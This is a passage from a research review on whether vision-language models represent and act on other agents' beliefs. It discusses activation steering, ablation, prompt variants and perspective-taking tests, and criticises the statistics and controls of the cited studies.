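| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
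| InternVL2.5-8B | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% |

Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure, meaning that the models encode the belief and use it to answer questions about belief and knowledge, but do not use it to choose an action.

A changed answer is not necessarily a better one, however. From the reported differences we can work out how accuracy on the belief question changed between α = −10 and α = 10:

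| Model | TB | FB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0 | −30.6 | −15.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +33.3 | −33.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | +5.6 | −15.3 | −4.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −36.1 | −4.2 | −20.1 |

Average accuracy was never higher at α = 10, the setting that pushes towards "this statement about the belief is correct". In the clearest case, Gemma-4 gained 24 right answers in the TB layouts and lost 24 in the FB layouts, as we would expect if steering only made the model more likely to answer that the protagonist saw the event. Majumdar and colleagues also report that steering improved belief and knowledge answers by 2.7 to 10.6 points, averaged over protagonists. They chose the better of the two values of α and the best of three directions each time, so some of that gain may be luck.

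#### Why the action answers did not move

Before any steering, all four models recommended holding on to the lever in every case for both lever-holders. Majumdar and colleagues write that the answers were mixed at the start, but they were mixed only when the protagonist was the traveller. If steering lowers a model's probability of "hold" from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same and the flip rate is zero. The probabilities would show whether steering had any effect. Zhu and colleagues published such probabilities for Mistral-7B.

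Steering along the intent direction also changed no action answers for the first lever-holder in any model. This should have been the positive control, since the intent probes predict the right action. Its failure suggests that this kind of steering has little effect on action answers in general, so the experiment cannot show that belief information in particular fails to affect them. The only larger effect came from steering along the knowledge direction in InternVL2.5, which changed 15.3% of the answers.

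The traveller is a fairer test because Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT-Video did not always give the traveller the same advice. The belief direction raised accuracy on the traveller's action by 4.0 points in Qwen2-VL and not at all in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. This supports the researchers' conclusion, although the statistical limits are wide. Across all 108 measurements, the researchers can rule out an improvement of more than 18.7 points in action answers, compared with 22.9 points for the belief control.

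In text-only models, a belief direction can affect answers about actions. Zhu and colleagues applied the joint direction from belief questions while Mistral-7B predicted what a character would do. False-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, and true-belief accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The lack of an effect in Relay Chain may therefore be specific to the task or the models.

#### Removing the belief direction and changing the prompt

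Majumdar and colleagues tested several other explanations. Perhaps the push was too weak, so they tried to remove the belief direction from the heads' outputs:

$$z \leftarrow z - c\,\sigma\,(u \cdot z)\,u, \qquad c \in \{0.5, 1, 2, 5\}$$

The difference between true-belief and false-belief accuracy on the action question stayed almost the same, while accuracy on the belief question moved towards chance. The paper describes c = 1 as the standard removal, but it removes the whole component along the direction only if σ = 1. With σ = 0.2, it removes a fifth. Other heads and earlier tokens also keep their information about the belief. The result therefore gives some support to the claim that the models use what the probes read, but it does not show what they would do without that information.

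They also tried 12 versions of the prompt, including ones with a reminder of the costs, step-by-step instructions or worked examples. One version stated outright that a lever-holder should release the lever only if it can see that the other agent has crossed. A prompt passed if a lever-holder's action was right more than half the time in both TB and FB layouts. According to the main text, no prompt worked, but the figure marks five of 192 combinations of prompt, model and protagonist as passing.

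With numerical costs in the prompt, Gemma-4 reached 70% on TB and 86% on FB for the second lever-holder. A strategy that doesn't use what the protagonist can see gives the same answer in both layouts. That answer is right in only one layout in the 100 scenarios where the event happens, and can be right in both in the 50 where it does not. The strategy's TB and FB accuracies can therefore add up to at most 133%, while Gemma-4's add up to 156%. Majumdar and colleagues do not count this as acting on belief, apparently because accuracy was higher on FB than on TB, but an agent that acted perfectly on what it saw would score 100% on both. If the figures cover the usual mix of scenarios, Gemma-4's answers did depend on what the protagonist could see. This is one result picked from many, so someone should repeat it.

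A control on CLEVR, a dataset of pictures of simple geometric objects, showed that the same kind of steering can change answers in other tasks. Gemma-4's accuracy at counting objects rose from 20% to 80% with steering along the direction for shape, but only to 46% with steering along the direction for counting. The effect of steering therefore seems to depend little on what the direction is supposed to encode. *CARD* includes no steering along random directions, so we cannot tell how much of the change in the belief answers depends on what the belief directions encode.

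Steering at other tokens in Qwen2-VL changed accuracy on the action question by at most 0.3 points. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, steering did not change the first lever-holder's action answers. TB accuracy stayed at 30.6% and FB accuracy at 100%, the same scores a model would get by always recommending holding. Majumdar and colleagues limit their conclusions to one gridworld and make no claims about models of 40 billion parameters or more, competitive settings or real-world video.

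Small VLMs also struggle in behavioural tests that require acting on another agent's beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 open VLMs with up to 15 billion parameters, each controlling two agents in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knows which box holds a reward and has to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Telling this agent to reason about the other's beliefs did not reliably change its behaviour in the expected way. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 moved and looked towards the right box when its role was to help, but its partner's choices hardly followed these signals. The task is solvable, since a hybrid system with a hand-built theory-of-mind module succeeded in all conditions. The study did not examine activations, so it cannot show whether the VLMs lacked the beliefs or failed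 to use them.

### Four criteria for a belief representation

Steering tests whether the model uses a representation, but a representation has to do more than affect answers to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These criteria are meant for a language model's own beliefs about the world, so each needs some adjustment for beliefs that a model attributes to someone else.

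A representation is normally accurate if it matches the truth on subjects the model knows about. An accurate representation of an attributed belief has to match what the character believes, so in a false-belief scene it marks a false statement as believed. Mistral-7B's best heads match the character's belief in about 78% of cases. The belief probes for Relay Chain are more accurate, but their labels record what the protagonist saw.

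A coherent set of beliefs obeys the rules of logic and probability, so a model that represents a statement as probably true should represent its negation as probably false. In GridToM, a probe would fail this test if it gave a probability of 0.8 to both "the white agent is in the purple room" and "the white agent is in the red room", because the yellow agent has no reason to believe both. Researchers could check this with the statement pairs they already have. Coherence is a reasonable requirement in simple gridworlds, but real people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and an accurate representation of those beliefs would be incoherent too.

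Uniformity requires the model to represent beliefs in the same way across different subjects. For attributed beliefs, it should also extend across agents, so a direction found with the yellow agent's beliefs should work for the white agent's. The best evidence again comes from text-only models. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B on ToMi stories with the joint direction from BigToM, false-belief accuracy rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for random directions. Accuracy over all ToMi questions rose by only 1.9 points. None of the VLM studies transferred a probe direction to another dataset in this way.

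A model uses a representation when the representation guides what the model does. It might use a belief it attributes to a character to answer a question about the character, predict the character's next move or choose an action in a shared task, and it might manage one of these but not the others. A direction can also influence answers about beliefs without being specific to beliefs. In text-only work by Sahin and colleagues, directions derived from outdated photographs changed those answers as well.

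### The strongest vision-language models of 2026

Most of the VLMs in the probing and steering studies have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest models are available only through their companies' services, so outside researchers can test their behaviour but not examine their activations. In these tests, the models do considerably better than GPT-4o did in 2025, though their results are uneven.

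Liu and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B both scored 51.3% on EgoToM's belief questions, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o and about 70% for people. Neither Gemini-3-Flash-Preview nor Qwen3-VL-235B is among the strongest models of late 2026.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests perspective taking in more recent models, using pictures of numbered blocks on a table. A "director" faces the model from the other side, and a partition hides the largest block from the director's view. When the director says "move the largest block", the right choice is the largest block the director can see. Five of six GPT models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, chose the hidden block in at most 7% of their replies.

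When the prompt first asked which blocks the director can see, the models mostly answered correctly, but then chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often than without that question. Qwen3.8-27B chose it 17 points more often. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, received only the version with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning suggests that a model may recognize what the director can see without using it to choose a block. In 318 of the 334 replies in which it chose the hidden block after answering the question, its reasoning treated that block as hidden from the director. It often interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view. When the prompt added that the director does not know about hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones, each model correctly reported the director's view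 but still chose the hidden block in fewer than 1% of its replies.

The task concerns what a person can see, so it is closer to the belief labels in Relay Chain than to a false-belief test. Guo and colleagues show that asking a model for a report can itself cause a wrong action, so a correct report followed by a wrong action does not necessarily show that the model failed to use the information. They recommend testing the same action with and without the question. Four of the 12 prompts in *CARD* told the model to work out what the protagonist could see before choosing an action, so the instruction may have affected its choice.
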